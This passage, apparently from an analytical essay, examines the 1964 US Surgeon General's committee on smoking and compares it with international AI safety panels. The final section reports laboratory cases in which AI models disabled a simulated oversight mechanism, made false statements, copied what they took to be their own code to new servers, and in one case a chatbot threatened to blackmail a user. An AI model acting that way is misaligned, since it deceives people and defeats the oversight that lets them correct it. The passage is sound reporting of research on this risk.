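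Six verdicts are too few to establish that an odds ratio of 3 was a threshold, although it looks like one. Even if the odds ratio had been irrelevant, the three causal verdicts would have had a 1 in 20 chance of matching the three highest ratios, because there are 20 ways to pick three verdicts out of six. The 1982 odds ratio for the oesophagus was 3.11, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.54 to 3.81, so it could easily have fallen below 3. A mortality ratio of 3 does not separate the verdicts either. In 1964 the mortality ratio was 3.4 for cancer of the oesophagus and 4.1 for oral cancer, and the committee did not say that cigarettes caused either of them.

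Nearly all the 1964 studies of oesophagus and bladder cancer were positive, yet neither disease got a causal verdict, so consistency was not enough. Parascandola and colleagues thought consistency had counted for less, which is less certain. By their count, 14 of 17 studies of cancer of the larynx were positive in 1964, when smoking was called a cause, compared with 16 of 18 for bladder cancer in 1982, when it was not. But they counted three of the prospective studies of the larynx as neutral, while the committee found more deaths than expected among smokers in all seven, which would make the count 17 out of 17.

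They also reported that the committee discussed specificity and the temporal relationship only for lung cancer, which seems right for the temporal relationship but not for specificity. In the Public Health Service report, the committee described the strength and specificity of the link with bladder cancer as "obviously of low order", and it rated specificity lower for oral cancer than for lung cancer. But its only evidence of low specificity for bladder cancer was the mortality ratio of 1.9, so here too specificity added no information beyond strength.

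### Why the larynx passed and the oesophagus failed

The evidence on these two cancers was fairly similar. Nobody had reported trying to produce either one in animals with tobacco smoke. Alcohol was a suspected cause of both. Neither had increased nearly as much as lung cancer, and for each, the committee suggested that other causes might have declined while cigarette smoking rose.

Cancer of the larynx had a higher mortality ratio than cancer of the oesophagus, although that ratio was based on only 75 deaths among cigarette smokers, compared with 14 expected. Smoke passes over the larynx on its way to the lungs, and every study that examined inhaling found some link with cancer of the larynx. The committee called the parallel with lung cancer "remarkable". Two studies examined inhaling and cancer of the oesophagus and found no link. The committee thought that smokers might be swallowing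 the harmful substances instead, but it had no evidence of this.

Parascandola and colleagues found that evidence of rising risk with heavier smoking was weaker for the cancers that the committee did not call causal. That is true of the retrospective studies. But the committee also had figures from six of the prospective studies:

| Cancer | Ratio at a pack a day or less | Ratio at more than a pack | Increase |
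|---|---|---|---|
| Larynx | 5.3 | 7.5 | 42% |
| Oesophagus | 3.0 | 4.9 | 63% |
| Bladder | 1.4 | 3.1 | 121% |

By this measure, the two cancers that failed had steeper gradients than the one that passed.

Alcohol made it harder to judge whether smoking causes cancer of the oesophagus. In 1961 Wynder and Bross reported that tobacco was not linked to the disease among people who did not drink, but that among drinkers the risk rose with the number of cigarettes. If they were right, drinkers could lower their risk by giving up cigarettes, so smoking would still be a cause in the counterfactual sense. The committee thought it unwise to go further on the basis of one study.

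The decision on the oesophagus was therefore defensible but close, and the committee gave no rule to explain why it judged smoking to be a cause of one cancer and not the other. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians had not blamed cigarettes for any cancer except lung cancer, so the committee was not especially timid.

The judgement on oesophageal cancer had changed by 1980, when the Surgeon General called smoking a cause of it in women "as well as in men". The Surgeon General (1982) called smoking a major cause. By then, three more retrospective studies had raised the pooled odds ratio from 2.38 to 3.11. Pathologists who examined tissue from 1,268 men at autopsy had found abnormal cells in the oesophagus much more often in smokers. Researchers had also shown that benzo(a)pyrene, a carcinogen in smoke, could enter the cells lining the oesophagus.

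Smoking took longer to be recognised as a cause of bladder cancer. Interest in a link had begun in 1955, when Holsti and Ermala painted tobacco tar on the lips and mouths of mice. None of the mice got mouth cancer, but 10% developed bladder tumours. A second laboratory, using different methods and strains, could not reproduce the result. In people, the committee had four retrospective studies of men, which all found an association, but two of the three that included women found none among the women. The 1982 report called smoking a "contributory factor" and added that this did not exclude a causal role. The Surgeon General called it a cause in 1990. The pooled odds ratio had fallen from 2.28 in 1964 to 2.02 in 1982, so the association had not become stronger. But chemists had by then identified substances in smoke, such as 2-naphthylamine, that could explain how it caused cancer in an organ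 it never touched.

### Lung cancer in women

The committee did not judge whether smoking causes lung cancer in women, for whom it had much less data. Lung cancer killed about 5,700 American women in 1961, compared with 33,200 men.

Still, the committee could have said more about women. It had explained the difference between men's and women's death rates partly with a calculation that assumed smoking caused lung cancer in women too. Pathologists had also found the same kinds of airway damage in women who smoked as in men who smoked, though the women had fewer atypical cells than men who smoked as much. The calculation and the pathology made it unlikely that women were immune, but neither measured their risk.

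In 1967 the Surgeon General reported that new evidence had strengthened "the causal relationship of smoking to lung cancer in women", and the 1980 report stated outright that smoking causes lung cancer in women. By then the effects of smoking were showing in women's lung cancer death rate, which rose by 263% between the early 1950s and the late 1970s, compared with 192% for men. *Advances in Knowledge of the Health Consequences of Smoking*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, adds that the rate among women who smoked had more than quadrupled since the early 1960s, while the rate among women who did not smoke had not risen.

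### Coronary heart disease

Coronary heart disease was the most important disease that the committee declined to say smoking caused. It accounted for 45% of the excess deaths among cigarette smokers in the seven prospective studies, but its mortality ratio was only 1.7, low enough that bias and confounding could explain much of it. The committee also had no convincing mechanism. Nicotine has immediate effects on the heart and blood vessels, but the committee thought these did not explain the higher death rate well.

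On smoking and coronary disease, the committee formally concluded that "it is not clear that the association has causal significance". In the summary, however, it wrote that it was more prudent to assume that smoking caused the extra deaths than to wait for certainty. It pointed out that doctors already took measures against high blood pressure, high cholesterol and obesity, although nobody had proved that these caused coronary disease either.

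Here the committee came closest to Lilienfeld's distinction between enough evidence to act on and enough to treat a cause as proved. This was a sensible way to handle a disease that killed so many people. But it let anyone who wanted to play down the danger quote the report as saying that the cause was unproved, and omit that the evidence was enough to act on.

In 1979 the Surgeon General concluded, in similarly cautious language, that smoking caused coronary disease "for the purposes of preventive medicine". The ratio of smokers' to non-smokers' death rates from the disease had not grown by then. In a Swedish study that followed about 25,000 men from 1964 to 1979, cigarette smokers died of coronary disease 1.48 times as often as men who had never smoked. So a ratio well below 3 did not rule out a causal verdict once there was enough other evidence.

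### Chronic bronchitis and emphysema

The committee blamed cigarettes for bronchitis but not for emphysema, in which the walls of the lung's air sacs break down. The strength of the association cannot explain this difference, because the prospective studies counted the two diseases together and found a single mortality ratio of 6.1.

The committee reached different conclusions about chronic bronchitis and emphysema because of the biological evidence. Chronic bronchitis involves a persistent cough and too much mucus, and smokers had more of both. Pathologists had found enlarged mucous glands and extra mucus-producing cells in smokers' airways, and experiments had shown that smoke could stop the cilia from clearing the lungs. For emphysema, the committee had evidence that torn air-sac walls had a "remarkably close association" with smoking, but it was not certain that this damage was the same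 thing as the disease. Parascandola and colleagues found that evidence from human tissue also seemed to matter a great deal in the committee's judgments on the four cancers.

The Surgeon General's 2004 report still quoted the committee's 1964 sentence on bronchitis as the strongest earlier conclusion on chronic obstructive lung disease, a category that covers both bronchitis and emphysema. By 1989 the Surgeon General was also calling smoking the major cause of emphysema.

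### A habit or an addiction?

The committee also had to decide whether smokers were addicted. Maurice Seevers, its pharmacologist, led this work. In *Characterization of the Tobacco Habit and Beneficial Effects of Tobacco*, chapter 13 of the 1964 report, the committee called smoking a "habituation", not an addiction, using the World Health Organization's (WHO) 1957 definitions. Under these definitions, a drug addict is intoxicated, has an overpowering desire for the drug, tends to increase the dose, usually depends on it physically, and harms society as well as himself. A habitual user wants the drug but is not compelled to take it, depends on it only psychologically, and harms mainly himself.

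The committee argued that smokers cannot keep increasing their dose because too much nicotine makes them ill. It acknowledged that people who stopped could have restlessness, insomnia and tremor, but said these symptoms were mild and too variable in their timing to count as a true withdrawal syndrome. It also noted that psychiatrists traced addiction to serious personality defects, and that hardly anyone would say all smokers needed mental care. This last argument is weak because it rules out in advance the possibility that tens of millions of ordinary people were addicted. The committee added that calling smoking a habit did not mean it was easy to give up.

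Mars and Ling (2008) interviewed Charles LeMaistre, who recalled that the other members thought smoking was addictive in the everyday sense of an overpowering need. But they agreed with Seevers that they could not depart from the WHO's classification. The disagreement was therefore more about what "addiction" meant than about the evidence. "Habituation" was a fair label under the 1957 definitions, since cigarettes do not intoxicate people, but the committee could have said that the definitions did not suit tobacco well. The Royal College had already written about tobacco addiction in 1962.

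Seevers was also a consultant to the American Tobacco Company, and had received research money from it, when Terry's office invited him to join the committee. He declared the consultancy, and the office decided it had no bearing on his appointment. He gave it up while he served, but a company memorandum records that he wanted it back afterwards. In 1960 he had helped stop the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs from issuing a statement against smoking, but neither this nor his link to the company broke the rule against public positions.

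Seevers's insistence on the WHO's definitions is odd, because in a 1962 paper he had called the terms "habituation" and "addiction" "beyond salvage" for scientific use. He also belonged to the WHO expert committee that met in December 1963 and replaced both terms with "dependence". LeMaistre told Mars and Ling that the text of the report was final by the middle of 1963. But the Advisory Committee's members were still correcting proofs just before Christmas, so Seevers may have had time to warn them of the change.

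Mars and Ling call the evidence of industry influence suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right. The American Cancer Society had nominated Seevers, and he signed a verdict on lung cancer that was far more damaging to his former client than the word "addiction" would have been. The committee also had other reasons for caution. The National Library of Medicine notes that scientists did not yet fully understand nicotine's addictive properties. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents, calling smoking an addiction did not fit some members' view of the cigarette's place in society.

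The Surgeon General (1988) reversed the verdict in a report devoted to nicotine addiction. Its main conclusions were that tobacco is addictive, that nicotine is the drug responsible, and that the process resembles addiction to heroin and cocaine. The Surgeon General repeated these conclusions in 2010. Some researchers still dispute that nicotine is the drug responsible, as in the commentary *If the data contradict the theory, throw out the data*.

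The 24-year delay helped the tobacco companies in court. In 1980, a Tobacco Institute employee reported lawyers' warning that the industry could not defend smoking as a "free choice" if the smoker was addicted. Mars and Ling found that the companies' expert witnesses kept using the 1964 definition of addiction into the 1990s.

### How the verdicts held up

Later Surgeon General's reports did not withdraw any of the committee's four causal verdicts (cancers of the lung and larynx in men, chronic bronchitis, and lip cancer in pipe smokers). The next table lists ten conditions for which the committee withheld a causal verdict. The dates come from the 1989 and 2004 reports, and "by" means the verdict may have changed earlier.

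| Condition | Mortality ratio in 1964 | When the Surgeon General called smoking a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 6.1 (with bronchitis) | By 1989 |
| Oral cancer other than lip | 4.1 (with lip) | By 1980 |
| Cancer of the oesophagus | 3.4 | By 1980 |
| Peptic ulcer | 2.8 | 2004, in people infected with *Helicobacter pylori* |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 2.2 | Not on the 2004 list |
| Bladder cancer | 1.9 | 1990 |
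| Coronary heart disease | 1.7 | 1979 |
| Stomach cancer | 1.4 | 2004 |
| Lung cancer in women | No data | 1967, restated in 1980 |
| Low birth weight | Not applicable | By 1989 |

The Surgeon General later concluded that smoking causes nine of the ten. Counting these nine and the committee's original four, the committee had identified only 4 of 13 true causal links, or 31%, and none of its four was wrong. We would expect this pattern from a panel that set a very high threshold, especially one that needed all ten members to agree.

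The committee's record is less conclusive than it looks, partly because four correct verdicts are a small sample. A panel whose causal verdicts were wrong half the time would still get four in a row right 6% of the time. The later verdicts drew on much new research, but they came from the same office, which may have been slow to admit mistakes. Cigarettes also turned out to be unusually harmful. If the committee had judged a product that caused only one or two diseases, most of its refusals would have been correct.

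The committee had reason to be careful. Cirrhosis, for example, had a higher mortality ratio than bladder cancer or coronary disease, but smokers also drink more than non-smokers, and alcohol damages the liver. If the committee had blamed cigarettes for every condition in the table with a ratio of at least 2, it would have added five conditions to its list. Later reports support four of those additions, but not cirrhosis. The committee would still have left out coronary disease, which killed the most smokers but had a ratio below 2.

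The committee's reassuring judgments held up less well. It denied that smoking was an addiction and judged that the long-term toxicity of nicotine was probably not an important health hazard. By 1989, scientists regarded nicotine, along with carbon monoxide, as a major contributor to smokers' risk of heart disease.

For most of these conditions, the committee said only that the evidence was insufficient to call smoking a cause, not that smoking was harmless. But it used much the same language for emphysema, where smokers' lungs showed clear damage, as for cirrhosis, which had an obvious alternative explanation. Coronary disease was the only condition for which it advised readers to assume that smoking was a cause until the evidence was more certain.

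## What did the 1964 verdict change that earlier verdicts had not?

The committee reached the same conclusion about lung cancer in men as the Study Group in 1957, Burney in 1959 and the Royal College in 1962. Those verdicts had not persuaded most Americans. If the committee persuaded more people, the reason had to be something other than its conclusion, such as the way Terry chose its members, the new data, the government's backing or the publicity.

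### Saturday 11 January 1964

The committee finished its most quoted sentence at its last meeting, just before Christmas. The members had agreed that cigarette smoking was a health hazard "of sufficient importance", but after about 20 minutes they still could not agree on how to end the sentence. LeMaistre and colleagues recall that he then suggested "warrant appropriate remedial action", and the exhausted members accepted it. The committee could go no further toward a recommendation because decisions about action belonged to Phase II.

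On the morning of the release, staff brought copies of the 387-page report to the State Department auditorium. Newsweek's *Cigarette Smoking Is a Health Hazard* (1964) put the number of reporters at 125, while the CDC puts it at about 200. The reporters had at least an hour to read the report and could not leave to file their stories until the press conference ended. Terry told them that, as a doctor, he would advise young people not to start smoking and adults to stop.

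The first question was whether the report was now the official view of the Public Health Service. Terry said it was not, because his staff had yet to review it. He did not formally accept it until 27 January. Few people seem to have noticed the distinction. Time's 17 January issue already described the report as "backed by the full authority of the U.S. Government".

CBS broadcast a half-hour programme about the report that day, and NBC broadcast an hour-long one. *The New York Times* printed 14 related articles alongside its main story on Sunday. The Public Health Service planned to send a copy of the report to each of the country's 200,000 practising doctors. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Landmark 1964 Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health* shows Terry's covering letter, dated 15 January. Burney had published his statements in medical journals and sent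 them to state health officers and the American Medical Association (AMA), but not to the general public.

### What the tobacco companies said, and what they wrote to each other

Tobacco representatives sat in the auditorium with the reporters and issued statements that afternoon. George Allen of the Tobacco Institute and Howard Cullman, president of the Tobacco Merchants' Association and a director of Philip Morris, both endorsed the call for more research. Cullman added that the industry did not accept that tobacco contained any harmful agents. The response was milder than in 1962, when the companies used Hill and Knowlton to plan a public attack on the Royal College's report. However, Newsweek's coverage shows that LeMaistre and colleagues exaggerate when they write that the industry was almost silent for several weeks.

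In private, people in the industry differed about how much damage the committee had done. Davidson's *New Hope for Cigarette Smokers* (1964) reported that the industry called 11 January "The Day the Bomb Dropped". George Weissman, president of Philip Morris's tobacco company, was calmer. In a confidential memo of 29 January, described in SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking*, he called the report a "propaganda blast". He thought the public had reacted less severely than he had feared, and he wanted to give smokers a "psychological crutch" to keep smoking. According to Mother Jones' *1964 The scientist and the lawyer* (1996), the company's research director, Helmut Wakeham, told his superiors three weeks later that the industry had to produce evidence that its products were not harmful.

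Brown and Williamson's lawyer, Addison Yeaman, had started preparing in July 1963. He wrote that the company was selling an addictive drug, nicotine, and that he expected the committee to blame cigarettes for lung cancer. In a cable that month, quoted in Frontline's *Act I, Scene 3*, he called it "undesirable" to submit some of the latest research to the Surgeon General. Frontline says the withheld findings included studies of nicotine's addictiveness, which would have been useful to the committee that went on to call smoking a habit.

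Terry evidently knew nothing about this. In a speech on 25 February 1964, quoted by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, he praised the industry's "complete cooperation" with the committee and said the industry might become his most effective ally.

### Did anyone call the committee unfair?

LeMaistre and colleagues report only one accusation of bias from a politician, made before the committee had done any work, and it alleged bias in favour of the tobacco industry. On 9 November 1962 Clark MacGregor, a Republican congressman from Minnesota, wrote to Terry that members recommended by the industry would have a conflict of interest. Terry defended the committee by citing the veto, replying that he had appointed nobody unless the health organisations, the government departments and the industry all agreed that the man was competent and unbiased.

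After the report's release, the critics who spoke up attacked the evidence. Joseph Berkson still thought it "very doubtful" that smoking caused lung cancer, as Life's *Verdict on Cigarets* (1964) reported. He repeated his complaint about Hammond's sampling, and he and others pointed again to the failed animal experiments.

The companies did question people's motives at other times. In November 1954 the president of R. J. Reynolds, E. A. Darr, accused the American Cancer Society of trying to destroy the cigarette industry. In 1986 Surgeon General C. Everett Koop released a report on the dangers of breathing other people's smoke, and the industry campaigned against it, in part by calling it political and questioning his motives. Unlike the 1964 committee, neither the society nor Koop had been chosen with the companies' help.

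The veto was probably not the only reason for the companies' restraint. Weissman's memo suggests that they also saw little reason to start a public fight over a bad story they thought was fading. LeMaistre and colleagues also think the companies kept quiet partly to keep the subject out of the news. A wish to avoid publicity would have produced the same restraint as the veto, so the lack of attacks is only moderate evidence that the veto worked.

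### The American Medical Association and its members

The AMA had undercut Burney in 1959. In 1964 its president, Edward Annis, urged Americans to pay careful attention to the committee's report and to the "strong evidence linking smoking to cancer". But he said it was unrealistic to expect people to quit suddenly, and the AMA did not endorse the report.

The AMA had other interests to consider. *The Conspiracy Theory and Tobacco Litigation* (Solberg, 1997) describes a five-year, $10 million research contract between the AMA and six tobacco companies that began the month the report was released. The AMA also wanted congressmen from tobacco states to support its campaign against Medicare, the proposed public health insurance for the elderly. On 28 February its executive vice president, F. J. L. Blasingame, advised the Federal Trade Commission against relying on warning labels, arguing that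 the hazards of excessive smoking were already "common knowledge" (Cry Wolf Project, *Letter from Dr. F.J.L. Blasingame, AMA Executive Vice President*). Yet the AMA's brochure for the public that year described experts as divided.

At the AMA's annual meeting in June, delegates submitted 12 resolutions supporting the committee's conclusions, but the leadership settled on the weaker statement that smoking had a "significant relationship" to lung cancer. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *After 14 Years, AMA Admits the Surgeon General Was Right After All* reports that the AMA did not acknowledge the health problems described in the report until 1978, after taking $18 million from tobacco companies.

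Three members of the Surgeon General's committee later sat on the AMA committee that distributed this money. Maurice Seevers chaired it, and Charles LeMaistre and John Hickam served alongside Paul Larson, lead author of the industry-funded handbook that they had declined to rely on in 1962. Solberg found that at least 247 of the AMA committee's 795 grants went to institutions its members represented. The grants cannot explain the 1964 verdict, which came before them and went against the companies. But they show that Terry's selection rules, which covered only a candidate's past, left members free to accept tobacco money for their institutions afterwards.

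Individual doctors moved faster than the AMA. In a 1960 survey, 33% of doctors said smoking was definitely a cause of lung cancer and another 31% said it probably was. A 1965 survey of health professionals, including more than 5,000 physicians, found that over 90% associated smoking with lung cancer. "Associated" is a weaker word than "cause", so opinion may have changed less than the figures suggest. The share of doctors who smoked had also already fallen from 60% in 1949 to 30% in 1964. Still, in a 1965 survey in Oregon, 36% of physicians said they had changed their own tobacco use in response to the report.

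### What the public believed

Pollsters asked about smoking and cancer several times, but they changed the wording of the question.

| Year | What people were asked | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Is smoking one of the causes of lung cancer? | 41% |
| 1958 | Does smoking cause cancer? | 44% |
| 1962 | Does smoking cause lung cancer? | 38% |
| 1966 | Is smoking a major or minor cause of lung cancer? | 40% major, 27% minor |
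| 1968 | Does smoking cause cancer? | 78% |

Public opinion hardly changed between 1954 and 1962, although Burney and panels in two countries had blamed cigarettes during those years. The CDC uses the 40% from 1966 to argue that public belief did not change dramatically after 1964 either. But people in 1954 were asked only whether smoking was "one of the causes", so it is fairer to compare their answers with the 67% who called it a cause of any kind in 1966. The National Library of Medicine, which gives the 1958 and 1968 figures, also concludes that the report affected public attitudes.

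The 1966 figure is a better measure of the committee's own effect, because by 1968 television stations were broadcasting free anti-smoking messages and the report was no longer the main thing Americans heard about smoking.

Smokers were harder to convince. In a 1966 Public Health Service survey, more than 60% agreed that the link with cancer was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics". The committee had written its chapter on causation partly to answer this objection. Well over half of smokers also thought that most people would not be convinced until the tobacco industry itself admitted the harm, even though the industry had approved the committee's ten members.

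### What people smoked

Americans smoked about 15% less in the three months after the report's release, but only 5% less over 1964 as a whole, according to Kenneth Warner's foreword to the book by LeMaistre and colleagues. If people normally smoke about the same amount in each quarter, the fall over the other nine months averaged about 1.7%. By the summer, therefore, most of the people who cut down in January had gone back to smoking as before, or other people were smoking more.

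The 5% drop somewhat understates the report's effect, because sales had been increasing and rose by nearly 3% in 1963. If they would have risen another 3% in 1964 without the report, Americans smoked about 8% less than they otherwise would have.

The fall also lasted longer than an earlier one. Cigarette consumption per adult dipped in 1953 and 1954, when newspapers first reported the research on cancer, but then climbed to new highs. After 1964 it recovered only partly. In 1966 it was 4,197 cigarettes, about 3% below the 1963 peak, which it never reached again.

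### The panel, the data or the publicity?

Several things were different in 1964, which makes it hard to tell how much the choice of an uncommitted panel mattered.

| Event | US government statement | US publicity | Uncommitted panel | Cigarettes per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early studies, 1953–54 | No | Heavy | No | Fell, then recovered |
| Burney, 1957 and 1959 | Yes | Little | No | Rose |
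| Royal College, 1962 | No | Some | No | Rose |
| The committee, 1964 | Yes | Heavy | Yes | Fell 5% |

Official standing alone was not enough, because Burney had it and smoking still increased. New data probably contributed little to the public's reaction. Hammond presented his huge analysis to an AMA meeting in Oregon in December 1963, but the day after the report's release, *The New York Times* ran a headline saying that cigarette sales were still rising. A month is a short time for such figures to change habits, but few smokers would have read them anyway.

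Publicity is the strongest rival explanation for the fall in smoking, since news stories in 1953 and 1954 had cut consumption without any government panel. It could easily account for most of the 15% drop in early 1964, much of which soon disappeared. But the panel was part of what was publicised, since Life and Time both emphasised who had reached the verdict. To separate the panel's effect from that of publicity, we would need a case in which the government gave equal publicity to a verdict from scientists who had already blamed smoking, and there is none.

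The panel's effect is easier to see in how other institutions responded. The AMA's journal had disputed an earlier verdict in 1959, but the AMA's president did not dispute this one, and the tobacco industry did not attack the panel's ten members. These responses probably helped the verdict last after the headlines stopped.

### Was it worth the wait?

The committee's report came 19 months after Terry announced the inquiry in June 1962. Over the ten years from that announcement, the committee's 5% fall in smoking would have applied for 101 of the 120 months, assuming it lasted. If Terry had instead issued an immediate verdict from the usual experts, it would have prevented as much smoking over the same period with a lasting fall of 4.2% (5 × 101/120). The wait was therefore worthwhile if the committee's procedure accounted for at least 0.8 of the 5 percentage points, or about a sixth of the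 effect.

That seems likely but not certain. The Royal College published an immediate verdict of this kind in 1962, and American smoking kept rising. A televised warning from Terry would presumably have had more effect, but he never gave one.

The years before 1962 are harder to defend. If the government had appointed a similar committee in July 1957, when Burney first blamed smoking, and it had also taken 19 months, it would have reported in February 1959, nearly five years before the real one. It would have had less evidence, and a cautious panel might have hesitated. But by then Cornfield and his colleagues had concluded that the evidence was good enough, and three large prospective studies had published results. The government's failure to start sooner caused much more of the delay than the committee's work did.

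### What became of Phase II

The committee had called for remedial action, and the form of that action was supposed to be decided in Phase II. At the press conference, Terry could not say when recommendations would be developed. When reporters pressed him, he listed four possibilities: public education, ingredient lists on packets, health warnings and limits on advertising. In his February speech he promised a programme lasting at least ten years, aimed mainly at stopping young people from starting to smoke.

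Phase II never took place in the form agreed in 1962. LeMaistre and colleagues blame the change of president. Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, needed votes from tobacco-state congressmen for civil rights and his other programmes. Philip Morris had also hired Abe Fortas, Johnson's personal lawyer and confidant, as a lobbyist. Their explanation is plausible, but Phase II had weak support even under Kennedy. Anthony Celebrezze, the secretary of Terry's department, had said in 1962 that it was not the federal government's job to tell citizens to stop smoking.

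Others acted in its place. The Federal Trade Commission was the best prepared, partly because Senator Maurine Neuberger of Oregon and her aide Michael Pertschuk had been pressing it for months. A week after the report's release, the Commission announced that it would write rules for cigarette labels and advertising. In a memo of 29 January, Weissman recommended that the industry seek a mild federal labelling law to forestall action by the states. Congress passed such a law in 1965, and it also barred the Commission from regulating cigarette advertising for four years.

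The Public Health Service got a small office, the National Clearinghouse for Smoking and Health, in October 1965. Its budget was less than $2.5 million a year, while the tobacco companies were spending about $150 million a year on advertising.

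## How do international panels on AI risk choose their members and reach their findings?

Two international efforts now do for artificial intelligence roughly what the 1964 committee did for tobacco. They review research on a possible danger and leave decisions to governments. The International AI Safety Report is a series of reviews that began with a British-led summit in 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a United Nations body of 40 experts that first met in March 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

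### From Bletchley to the second report

In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the work, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. He and his writers published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. They also issued shorter updates between the full reports, including one on technical safeguards in November 2025, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

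*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full report, came out in February 2026. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code. It deals only with "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems. The first report had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the writers dropped these subjects, partly because the UN panel would cover broader concerns like these.

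### The chair, the writers and the governments

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules that officials wrote for the first report. Under these rules, the chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording.

The 2026 report names 33 writers besides Bengio. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, a French research institute, led them. Most of the others work at universities, think tanks or non-profit organisations, and none lists an AI developer as an employer. Bengio accepted people with public opinions. His 24 senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned for years that people could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology.

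Governments take part in the *International AI Safety Report* through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 report, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one representative, according to Bengio and colleagues. The United States is not among the 29. A members' list on the UK government's pages for the report shows that some nominees are academics, such as Brazil's André de Carvalho, while others advise governments, such as Mona Nemer, Canada's Chief Science Advisor. The nominees are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries.

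The 2024 rules require the advisory panel to meet at least twice per report and comment on drafts. The chair tries to get the members to agree and decides the matter himself if they cannot. Members who still disagree with the near-final text, including government nominees, may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they cannot block any of the wording.

Britain also has a role in the secretariat, which helps recruit the writers and coordinates edits after the advisory panel has commented. The secretariat's staff come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works.

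### What the AI companies contribute

Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed the 2026 draft, as did about 30 civil society organisations. One of these organisations, the AI Forum New Zealand, had also reviewed the first report. It described itself as one of only 80 organisations invited and set up a subcommittee because the work was confidential. Confidential review lets companies comment frankly, but readers can't see which changes a company asked for or got.

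The UK government states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first report, and that the chair and writers considered all feedback, including from industry, and included it where needed. If even one company comment changed the text, the first statement is not literally true, and it probably means that no company or government could order a change.

The companies may matter more as sources than as reviewers, because they run many of the tests on their own models. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any reference that an AI company published or that has mostly company authors. For example, they cited five sources for the finding that leading models are starting to show "situational awareness", which includes recognising when someone is testing them. Two of the five, Anthropic's document about its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's about GPT-5,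 have asterisks. The asterisk marks a possible bias, but readers still have to judge how much to discount the result.

### How the writers grade the evidence

Under the 2024 rules, the writers are to state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. The writers may use sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves quickly. They describe the evidence on each risk in ordinary words and list the main gaps. Neither the rules nor the 2026 report's glossary defines a scale of confidence.

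Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. For others, especially those that depend on future systems, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This table shows how they worded four of their findings.

| Risk | What they reported | How they described the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more "remains uncertain" |
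| Biological and chemical weapons | Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices | How far practical barriers still stop people "remains difficult to assess" |
| Jobs | No effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of lower demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations | "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts" |
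| Loss of control | Early signs of the relevant abilities, mainly in laboratory tests | "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" |

The finding on loss of control shows how the panels reason when the evidence is thin. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the systems would have to be able to undermine human control and tend to use that ability, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity.

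To assess ability, the writers cited experiments in which models were told to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when confronted. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they lost track of their progress on long tasks. The writers concluded that "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but that the relevant abilities were improving.

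The experiments are better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do, since telling a model to succeed at all costs encourages extreme behaviour. As evidence of tendencies, the writers had examples of existing systems that acted against their developers' intentions, such as a chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user. They said it was unclear whether such cases were early signs of anything worse.

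They also reported that experts disagree widely about loss of control of AI. Some think it could plausibly lead to human extinction. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The writers did not choose between these views or give a probability. For AI capabilities in general, they used four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress.

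The report's conclusion claims "a high degree of convergence" on its core findings, including that safeguards are improving but insufficient. Contributors still differed on how fast AI will improve and how severe the risks may become. Governments most need answers to those questions, so the agreement is less useful than it sounds.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues explain their task in terms of an "evidence dilemma": AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly. Governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

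The report itself has this problem. It used evidence published before December 2025, and noted that the tasks AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) can complete had doubled in length about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, agents could complete tasks 3.3 times as long (2 to the power of 12/7) a year after the cut-off. In July 2026 the UN panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks. At four months, the tasks would be eight times as long after a year.

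Neither body recommends a way to resolve the dilemma. The 2024 rules require neutrality on policy, and the 2026 report "does not make specific policy recommendations". The report argues that a shared scientific account lets each government act according to its own community's values and needs.

The UN panel also uses the term, but in its version, governments need evidence to make good decisions, and by the time they have it, it may be too late. This leaves out the drawbacks of acting too early, so it gives governments more reason to act soon than Bengio and colleagues' version does.

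### The UN panel

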